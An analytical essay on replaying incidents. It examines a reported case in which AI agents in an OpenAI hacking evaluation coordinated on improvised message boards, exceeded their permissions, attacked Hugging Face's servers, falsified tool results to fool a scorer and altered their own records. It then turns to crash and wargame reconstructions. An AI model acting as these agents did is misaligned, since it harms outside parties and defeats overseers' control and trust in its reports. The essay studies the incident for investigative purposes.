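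### Why unsolved tasks filled the message board

No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Here we know the size of both groups, so the formula for comparing rates gives

(0.93 / 0.07) ÷ (198 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they can have discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

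A link this strong is very unlikely to be chance, but it has more than one possible explanation. An agent may cheat because it has concluded that its task is impossible. Or it may have more time to find the board, since agents stop when they solve their task and otherwise keep working. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI should remove the broken tasks or let agents report them. If the second is right, difficult but solvable tasks are risky too, and smaller budgets would help.

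OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort, meaning more tokens to spend on thinking, were more likely to use the board. The same pattern would appear if the risk per unit of effort were constant. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board with each unit of effort, its chance of having found it is about 10% after 10 units and 63% after 100. OpenAI says that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked, but to establish that they became more reckless, it would have to show that the risk per unit of effort rose. Timing may also have contributed to the pattern, because OpenAI launched agents in batches, and an agent that started on July 11 found a much busier board than one that started on July 8.

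Some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved may also be impossible to solve as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30 to 40% of the target programs through the intended flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If the estimate is right, models must have found the flag in some of these tasks by other means.

A replay could test these explanations. Investigators could give the same model an impossible task and a repaired version of it, with the same budget, and count how often the model exceeds its permitted limits on each. They could also let the model declare a task impossible without losing points.

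Another experiment could change what the agents believed about the scorer. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. The rule should have discouraged cheating, but it also gave the agents a reason to attack Hugging Face. Without the rule, more of them might have cheated by submitting the flag, and fewer might have attacked another company. The paper they found online suggested the same rule, so investigators would have to change both the instructions and the paper. Outsiders would also need the original prompt, which OpenAI did not publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

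### What training rewarded

OpenAI also searched records of the models' training, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

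These records are good evidence that the tendencies existed before July, but weaker evidence that the rewards created them. Training also makes a model more capable, and a more capable agent will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI doesn't compare the run with a similar one in which cheating wasn't rewarded. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* cites earlier experiments in which this type of training made OpenAI models more likely to side with the grader against the user or developer. Those experiments make this explanation more plausible, but don't prove it for this incident.

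Retraining the model without parts of its data, as METR has suggested, would be expensive. A cheaper test would use versions of the model that OpenAI saved at different points in training. Investigators could give each version the same impossible task and the same tools, and count how often it went beyond what it was allowed to do. They would also need to measure each version's hacking ability, to see whether that alone explained any rise. OpenAI has moved the saved versions into restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible.

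### How rare was the "confluence"?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier involving "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists three factors, but its own evidence suggests that none of them was rare.

| Ingredient | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents in training met tasks they couldn't complete on May 8 and 12 |
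| Persistence | OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers get |
| Messages between agents | Agents used improvised message boards in May and June as well as July |

The ingredients were also connected. An impossible task keeps a persistent agent searching, and an agent that keeps searching is more likely to find a message board. If each ingredient occurred independently in 10% of runs, all three would coincide in one run in 1,000. But if the first occurred in 10% of runs and each of the other two then followed half the time, all three would coincide in one run in 40. In July, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands of agents used the main board, or between 1% and 6%. Any one agent was fairly unlikely to use it, but an evaluation of this size was likely to include some that did.

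OpenAI had accidentally run something like a replay. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the shared software service. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and within a day the agents had a new board. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about the new board founded another, which became the main one. The failure returned after a fresh start and despite the fixes, as we would expect if the cause were structural. The repeat was only partly independent, because the research model had trained while the earlier boards existed and may have learned to look for them.

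The agents' interest in Hugging Face also had precedents. In May, agents in other runs had twice used people's exposed login details on the site. The break-in to the company's own servers went much further, and depended on agents finding previously unknown flaws in its software. The break-in may have owed more to luck, and showing how much would require replays.

"Unexpected" is also hard to reconcile with the warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go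 rogue?* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had also heard warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", though this account is second-hand.

Hindsight may make these warnings stand out, since OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts came to nothing. But the responders had identified the message board at the time. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was. The attack may well have surprised them, but the company had most of the information it needed to anticipate something like it.

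### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues could check some of OpenAI's account. They spent six days at the company's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers, so they could describe what the agents did and wrote but not measure how often the model would do it again.

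OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how OpenAI had responded. Readers need that information to judge the claim of a "rare and unexpected confluence".

The findings depended heavily on which records OpenAI supplied. For most of the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators received a nearly complete set and first learned that agents had succeeded in altering some of their own records. To check that the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the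 exact action behind 93 messages and a likely source for six more.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests intended to fool the automated scorer, not people. They still complicate a replay because the transcript shows what the agent read but not what its computer did. Repeating the recorded commands would therefore produce a different state from the original. The byte-for-byte check that Canale and Soulis use could expose the mismatch if the original environment could be restored.

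Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. It examined 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Even accurate labels would not show whether the agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had known the flag was enough.

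Outsiders currently have few ways to insist on more disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU requires a company to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models only once the model is on the market. OpenAI never put the research model on the market. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

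### Why 1,200 agents are harder to replay than one

The engineers can replay the grinder refund by restoring one conversation and the shop's systems. To replay the attack, OpenAI would have to restore 1,200 agents, the message board, the software service and the relevant parts of the internet, all from the same moment. It would also need the order of events, because an agent's next step depends on which messages are on the board when it looks. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. Where they could check their estimates, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Some activity was missing because agents' computers occasionally reset and erased recent events from both the transcript and the agent's memory.

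Differences between replays can also grow faster when agents influence one another. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. If that agent had failed, the attack might have been much smaller, or another agent might have made the same discovery an hour later.

A simple model of contagion illustrates the problem. Suppose each agent that joins an attack leads R others to join, on average. If R is below 1, an attack that starts with one agent will involve an average of

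1 / (1 − R)

agents in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the attack can keep growing until it runs out of agents. A safeguard that makes each agent a little less willing to join could therefore end an attack or hardly affect it, depending on the starting value of R. For the same reason, OpenAI's 100-fold fall does not mean 100 times fewer large attacks. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models in its new evaluation could read other agents' messages.

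Because the agents influenced one another, 700 attackers also provide much less evidence than 700 independent runs would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations in a group of n as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the members' outcomes. For 1,200 agents, that is about 10 if ρ is 0.1 and only 2 if ρ is 0.5. To estimate the chance of a large attack to within 10 percentage points, investigators could need about 100 replays of the whole incident. That would mean 120,000 long agent runs, without counting the agents that never found the board.

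They would also have to decide how to handle interruptions. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's remaining main coordinators, and activity fell. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. A replay without this interruption might produce a much larger attack.

A more practical experiment would replay one agent and keep the other agents' messages as they were. Investigators could rerun it repeatedly from the moment it found the board and count how often it joined the attack. One agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it", so they could then remove all signs that others had joined and count again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a different agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute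 deadline. Replaying the paused agent with and without that message would show how much the pressure affected what it did next.

These replays would be reliable only for a short time, because the recorded messages stay the same even when the agent does something new. Groups of ten or twenty live agents could respond, but they might not develop the coordinators and specialists that emerged among 1,200.

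The original incident also contains some repetition. Agents founded message boards separately, and two agents invented personal mailboxes on the main board about five hours apart. Ideas that several agents had independently would probably turn up again in a replay. A discovery that only one agent made is harder to judge, because once that agent had posted it, the others had no need to make it themselves.

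### A decision that nobody can resample

None of these experiments would resample the on-call staff's decision to let the evaluation continue on June 27. To do that, OpenAI would have to return the same people to the same shift many times, with the same workload and knowledge. It can't, because it has no saved copy of their state of mind and they now know what happened next.

OpenAI could show a disguised version of the alert to other responders and count how many would stop the evaluation. If nearly all let it continue, the procedures or the information in the alert would probably be more to blame than the people on duty. But the participants would know they were in an exercise, and most would have heard about the Hugging Face attack, so they might be more cautious than the original staff.

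It is also unclear how much a different decision would have changed. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have ended those agents' runs. But OpenAI paused evaluations about a week later, after the outage, and the agents built a new message board soon after the restart. An earlier pause might only have made the same events happen sooner, unless it had led the people in charge to understand the board.

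To learn why they didn't, someone would have to interview the staff and read their messages, as the Columbia investigators did at NASA, and find out what happened after an internal team saw a message board in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

In the meantime, OpenAI has changed the rule for such decisions. When a serious alert about a model's behaviour reaches its safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI could try this rule on past alerts by giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. That would show how many harmless evaluations the rule would interrupt and whether it would have stopped the June evaluation.

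## Flight simulators and crash reconstructions

Investigators replayed plane and car crashes long before anyone replayed a language model. They understand the physics of a gliding aircraft or a braking car well enough to calculate where it will go. They know less about what the people involved would have done, and a replay's conclusion can depend on the investigators' assumptions about those people's actions.

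### Flight 1549 and the 35-second delay

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the plane reached only about 3,060 feet. About three and a half minutes after the collision, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated whether the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 could have reached an airport after the plane lost thrust in both engines. Its report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes tests in an Airbus simulator in France. Investigators matched the flight's weight, winds and path up to the loss of thrust. The pilots in the simulator knew what was coming and turned towards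 an airport as soon as the engines failed. They made 20 attempts, and the investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The success rate was 53%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 75%. On these figures, Sullenberger seems to have given up a roughly even chance of reaching a runway.

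But a real crew needs time to realise how much thrust it has lost and to decide what to do. Sullenberger took the controls 12 seconds after the collision and called for the emergency checklist 5 seconds later. After about a minute he told air traffic control that he might not make LaGuardia. The investigators therefore added one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and that landing failed. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

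One failure is weak evidence by itself, because even a landing that works nine times in ten will sometimes fail. The plane's glide performance makes the result more convincing. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines descends about 1,600 feet a minute and glides at most 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. A plane therefore loses about 930 feet in a 35-second delay, or up to 2.3 miles of gliding, and this plane was flying away from the airport. Runs with delays of 10 and 20 seconds would have shown how quickly the chance of a successful landing fell.

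Even without the delay, the results don't make turning back look wise. Pilots who knew exactly what would happen still failed in 7 of 15 attempts, and a failed attempt could have ended with a crash in Manhattan. Sullenberger called a turn towards LaGuardia "an irrevocable choice". CBS News headlined its 2010 story *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia*, although the story explained that the river had been the better choice. Replays with an immediate turn build in hindsight, since only someone who already knew the outcome could have turned that soon.

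Another set of runs showed that the plane's certification for landing on water assumed an angle of descent that most pilots couldn't achieve. The assumed angle was about half a degree, and Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, pilots aiming for half a degree came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. Without these runs, a post-mortem might have blamed the captain for the steeper angle instead of the certification standard.

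### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

The robotaxi company Waymo used replay to test how its software would have handled other people's accidents. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 and kept 72, excluding those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the software's range. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, mostly from police records, without knowing who wanted the results or why.

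The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The initiator is the driver who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and the responder is the one who had to react.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

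In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so in a replay of a crash where the original driver was speeding, it would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. To keep such luck from making the software look better than it was, the researchers timed each approach so that the two cars would still collide unless the software acted to prevent it.

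The simulations also kept the other road user on a fixed path, with no braking or swerving, even if the real person had tried to avoid the crash. That usually makes a crash harder to avoid, which biases the results against Waymo. But the simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so if the software braked hard to avoid one car, there was usually no vehicle behind to hit it.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks. The software avoided these crashes by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap, as it is designed to do. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, software may cause kinds of crashes that people don't, and a collection of human crashes can't reveal those.

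The researchers ran every case five times and kept the worst result. In each case, either all five runs ended in a crash or none did, so chance in the software hardly mattered, unlike in the grinder refund. The bigger uncertainty was in the reconstructions. The researchers generally didn't vary these, so repeating the runs didn't reduce that uncertainty. In some of the avoided crashes the cars missed each other narrowly, so a small error in a police record could have reversed the result.

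Comparing the software with the original drivers also favours the software, because the researchers selected those drivers for having been in a fatal crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher comparison, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. In 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. Much of the benefit in these emergencies could therefore come from replacing an inattentive driver with an attentive one, whether human or software.

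### What outsiders have checked since

Both Chandler studies come from Waymo. The main independent evidence is the cars' record on real roads, which is a different test from rerunning the simulations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

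The result varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, whose suburbs include Chandler, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people, though the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars did not use freeways during the study, and that they often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if they crash just as often.

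These figures support the general claim that the software drives more safely than people, but they can't confirm the results for fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that confirming those results would take more than 10 billion miles of driving, or 200 times as many as IIHS had.

Waymo used a similar simulation to defend its software after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. She had run out from behind a parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

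The safety researcher Philip Koopman objected, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the school traffic. Waymo's comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it can test their reactions but not their caution. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Over a given distance, the same braking removes the same amount from the square of the speed. Waymo's car lost at least

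17² − 6² = 253

and a car travelling at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose. If it had braked as hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) notes that the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The calculation ignores the fact that a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else. It still shows that the choice of starting point can decide the result, much as the immediate turn did for Flight 1549. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause.

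### Uber's replay of the Tempe death

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but was designed to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm.

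Uber revised the software and simulated the crash with the September 2018 version. The new version recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. The NTSB's report confirms that Uber ran this simulation, but attributes the result to Uber. Uber had an interest in a good result, and it tested the software on the crash that had prompted the changes. A good result shows that the repair works for that crash, but gives little idea of how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

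Volvo, which built the car, also had an interest in the answer, because Uber's system had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. But Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle and reported the whole range of results. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These figures assume perfect sensors. They also don't mean that the braking had an 85% chance of avoiding her, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range, not by how likely each one was.

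Neither company simulated the person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The police and the NTSB came closer by physically reconstructing the scene. Four nights after the crash, an officer in dark clothes stood in the road with a bicycle while another drove the same car slowly towards the spot. The investigators concluded that the operator could have seen the woman clearly for at least 5.6 seconds. Camera footage showed the operator looking down for most of that time, and records from streaming services showed that her account was playing a television programme. Rerunning the software could not have revealed what she could see or what she was doing, or that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the footage.

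A repair that works in a simulation also has to work on the road. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed. The count doesn't prove the update failed, because it doesn't include how many school buses the cars met before and after the update.

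### Which of these conditions AI replays meet

The Flight 1549 investigators had some evidence that their simulator was realistic. Every pilot managed a normal landing in it, and the real plane's angle when it hit the water fell within the range of the simulated ones. Waymo checks its simulated sensors against recordings from real cars. AI replays rarely include a comparable check, though OpenAI's replays of ordinary conversations did include one.

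The NTSB also stated its assumptions. Its report gives the number of discarded runs and notes that the immediate turn left out the time a crew needs to react. Without that note, the 53% would be misleading. Anthropic similarly warns readers about its simulated tool results, but OpenAI published too little about its 100-fold improvement to meet this standard.

The NTSB stayed independent even though it used Airbus's simulator. Staff from Airbus, the airline, the pilots' union and the French accident agency took part, but the NTSB led the work and published the results. In an AI equivalent, an outside investigator would choose the experiments and run them on the developer's computers. METR and Redwood's researchers could not do this with the main model at OpenAI.

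| Replay | Who or what made the decisions | Surroundings | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1549 | Other pilots, who knew what would happen | Flight simulator set to the recorded conditions | NTSB, with Airbus and others |
| Chandler | Waymo's software in place of a driver | Reconstructions, with other road users on fixed paths | Waymo |
| Tempe | A later version of Uber's software | Simulation based on the recorded crash | Uber |
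| Claude Mythos 5 | The same model | The recorded history, then tool results written by another model | Anthropic |

AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators. Anthropic could put the same model back at the same point with no knowledge of what came next, whereas the NTSB could not return Sullenberger to the cockpit without his memory of the accident, so it had to use other pilots and guess at a realistic delay. But the surroundings of an AI incident are harder to simulate. A flight simulator can calculate how an aircraft glides, but no equation predicts what a customer, a software library's staff or a thousand other agents will do in response to a new action.

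An AI replay can also include human oversight, and then the engineers need to allow for how people actually behave, as the 35 seconds did. Suppose the shop tests a rule that an employee must approve refunds above $100, and the replay assumes that the employee always checks the delivery date. Wrong refunds for grinders would fall from 40% of conversations to zero. If busy employees check only four requests in ten and approve the rest, the rate would fall only to 24%. The engineers could estimate how often employees check by mixing old requests into their normal queue and counting how many late ones they approve.

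## Historical wargames that rerun the past

Historians have a harder time rerunning events than crash investigators do, because a battle happens once, thousands of people influence it, and no equation covers everything they do. Yet a historian who writes that a decision lost a battle is already claiming that another decision might have won it. The British historian Michael Howard still thought it pointless to ask what else might have happened: "Grown-up historians don't waste time on counterfactuals."

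*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) explains that organisations have the same difficulty with rare events. The same conditions could have produced many different histories, so some of what an organisation learns from the one that happened will reflect chance. The paper discusses two remedies. An organisation can learn more from the one event by recording it in greater detail and having people with different views interpret it. It can also study events that didn't happen, including near misses and entirely hypothetical histories.

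March and colleagues judge these remedies by two standards. Learning is reliable if people in the organisation come to share an interpretation, and valid if the interpretation helps them understand and predict events. An invented history can produce reliable learning that isn't valid, because a good story may convince everyone of something false. Near misses are ambiguous too. When two aircraft almost collide, one manager may conclude that the system is dangerous and another that its pilots can cope with danger. March and colleagues warn that none of the methods they describe is guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance.

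### A German invasion, played once

In 1974, the *Daily Telegraph* and Paddy Griffith, who taught war studies at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, organised a wargame about Operation Sea Lion, Germany's plan to invade England in September 1940. StrategyPage's *Wargaming Seelöwe* describes several dozen players and umpires, many of them veterans of the war. Griffith kept the players apart and let them communicate only through simulated signals, so they had to act on partial information, as real commanders do.

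British and German officers played their own sides from separate command rooms. According to War History Online's *Operation Sealion*, the organisers used each side's known plans and unpublished Admiralty weather records for that September, and plotted the moves on a scale model of south-east England. The six umpires, three from each country, included Adolf Galland, a former senior Luftwaffe fighter commander, and Friedrich Ruge, a wartime German admiral.

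The Germans got ashore but could not hold their position once Britain controlled the air and the sea. Of the 90,000 troops in the invasion, 26,000 died in combat, 15,000 drowned, 33,000 became prisoners and about 15,400 returned to France, according to Powell's *When Hitler Invaded England … in 1974*. The umpires unanimously judged the invasion a devastating defeat, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Sea Lion (wargame)*.

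One defeat is weak evidence of the odds, since even a side with a 95% chance of winning would lose one game in 20. The six umpires' agreement doesn't help, because they were all judging the same game. To estimate the odds by counting wins and losses, Griffith would have needed to assemble his players dozens of times, and after the first game they would have known too much.

The assumptions may be more informative than the count. We Are The Mighty, a popular military site, reports that the organisers moved the Royal Air Force (RAF) back to Oxford, stopped the Royal Navy from opposing the landings, and gave the Germans complete surprise. It says that without these rules the defenders always destroyed the invasion force at sea. If that account is right, the Germans lost despite a large advantage, which is stronger evidence that the invasion would have failed than a loss on equal terms would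 be. The reason for the defeat also makes sense apart from the game, because an army that has crossed the sea needs ships to supply it.

But the organisers had decided in advance whether the troops would land, so the game could show what might happen to them after landing but not how likely they were to land. The evidence is also thinner than the game's fame suggests, because the full account is in a book by Richard Cox that *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) describes as fictionalised.

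### Dogger Bank, fought millions of times

Researchers can simulate a battle on a computer as often as they like if they can reduce it to rules. In *Weighing the Fog of War*, MacKay, Price and Wood chose the Battle of Dogger Bank, fought in the North Sea on January 24, 1915, because it was unusually simple. Five British battlecruisers chased three German ones and an older armoured cruiser, the *Blücher*. For most of the action, two lines of large ships fired at each other from a distance.

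The *Blücher* sank. German fire disabled the British flagship *Lion*, and confused signals from it ended the battle early while the other German ships escaped. The British concluded that a bad signal had denied them a decisive victory, and many historians later agreed.

The researchers' model comes from Frederick Lanchester, an engineer who published a theory of combat just before and during the First World War. He assumed that each side does damage in proportion to its own numbers. If A and B are the numbers of ships and a and b their effectiveness, then

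dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

so aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. With equally effective ships, five against four would leave the larger side with √(5² − 4²) = 3 ships when the smaller side had none. Numbers count for more than one might expect, since the side with more ships also loses them more slowly.

That version always gives the same result, so MacKay and colleagues added chance. They treated the gun turret as the unit of fighting power, and each simulated battle repeats these steps:

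1. The program picks a ship to fire. Ships with more working turrets and a higher rate of fire get picked more often.
2. It draws a random number to decide whether the shell hits.
3. If it hits, another draw decides whether it does serious damage, with a probability that depends on the shell and the target's armour.
4. A damaging hit usually knocks out one turret, but has a small chance of destroying or disabling the whole ship.

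Nobody knows exactly how accurate or resilient the ships were. The researchers began with estimates that averaged Dogger Bank and the much larger Battle of Jutland, fought 16 months later with largely the same ships. They then used a method called approximate Bayesian computation. The program draws a set of values, simulates the battle, and compares the hits received, turrets lost and ships lost on each side with the real figures. It keeps the values that come close enough and looks for better ones nearby, and the match required becomes gradually closer. The process took many millions of simulated battles, including ten series of 100,000 in the last stage.

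The model reproduced the number of hits well. Before the *Lion* and the *Blücher* dropped out, the British had taken 22 hits and the Germans seven. But in the simulations those hits usually did the British far more harm. In the actual battle they had lost two turrets and no ships by that point, whereas in the median simulation they lost a ship, and losses of up to three were plausible. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the British were very lucky, though they give only a "very low probability" and no figure. On this view, the signal that the British blamed for losing them a victory almost certainly saved some of their ships.

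When a simulation rarely reproduces what happened, either the event was a fluke or the simulation is wrong. Investigators of an AI incident face the same two possibilities if their replays rarely reproduce the failure. MacKay and colleagues argue that the real outcome was a fluke, because the ships, crews and tactics changed little between the two battles. The weakest part of their case is probably the risk of explosions. At Jutland, about 12% of hits knocked out a turret. At that rate, 22 hits would have knocked out two or three turrets, which is close to what the British lost. So most of the extra damage in the simulations probably comes from hits that destroy a whole ship, as happened to three British battlecruisers at Jutland. A 3% risk per hit would make at least one such loss in 22 hits about as likely as not.

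The model would overstate the danger at Dogger Bank if British crews were handling their ammunition more dangerously by the time of Jutland. The British fleet did put more emphasis on rapid fire between the two battles, but MacKay and colleagues found the evidence on the battlecruisers' safety precautions ambiguous and saw no clear sign that the danger had grown.

Even without the model, the British had reason to be less confident. By the rule of three, 22 hits without an explosion are consistent with a risk of up to about 13% per hit. Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers, instead took comfort from the lucky result, writing of the German shells, "I am sure we can stand a lot of it." His report in February 1915 recommended changes, but none to gunnery training or to the handling of ammunition, which was the most important lasting problem. The Germans, who had nearly lost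 the *Seydlitz* to an internal explosion, did learn from the battle.

Beatty could not have run this model because half of its data came from a later battle. MacKay and colleagues later wrote that the method works only in "very special, uncommon circumstances", when a situation is simple, the model has good foundations and researchers know the model's values closely. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the outcome was unlikely or the model was bad.

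### Reshuffling the Battle of Britain

Fagan and colleagues, who include the three Dogger Bank researchers, studied how close the Luftwaffe came to winning enough control of the air for an invasion, a question the Sandhurst organisers had settled by assumption. They used the bootstrap rather than modelling combat. This method treats each day of the campaign as a draw from all the days that could have occurred. The University of York compares it to a lotto machine with one ball per day. The program draws a ball, records that day's losses, puts the ball back, and repeats until it has a full campaign, so some days appear several times and others not at all.

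That gives the odds for the battle as it was fought. To ask what would have happened with different German choices, the researchers make some days more likely than others. If a campaign of N days should contain m days of a certain kind, and the record has n of them, each gets a probability of

m / (N × n)

In an example from the paper, one side used poor tactics for 70 days and good ones for the last 30. To see what would have happened if that side had switched after 40 days, the program gives each of the first 70 days a probability of 40/(100 × 70), or 0.57%, and each of the last 30 a probability of 2%.

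The researchers then needed a definition of defeat. They decided that the shortage of trained pilots was the RAF's tightest limit, and estimated its fighter strength after t days as

strength = initial pilots + 0.85 × 11 × t − pilots lost

About 11 new pilots arrived each day. The simulation counts each as 0.85 of an experienced pilot because new pilots were more likely to die or be wounded. One squadron lost 33% of its new pilots within a month, compared with 22% of its experienced ones. An invasion needed suitable tides, which came about every two weeks. In the simulation, Germany invades if British strength stays below a threshold from 15 days to 5 days before a suitable date.

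Nobody knows where that threshold was, so the researchers inferred it from the opinions of three imaginary historians, who gave Britain a 50%, 84% and 97.7% chance of winning the real air battle. They ran 100,000 reshuffled campaigns and found that thresholds of 1,437.5, 1,383 and 1,328.5 pilots matched these opinions. They then used those thresholds to run 10,000 campaigns for each alternative. The table shows how each historian's estimate of Britain's chances should change.

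| German campaign | Historian who thinks it was even | Historian who sees a moderate British margin | Historian who sees a wide British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | 50% | 84% | 97.7% |
| No switch to bombing London in September | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Early start and no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
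| Early start, more attacks on airfields, none on London | almost 0% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

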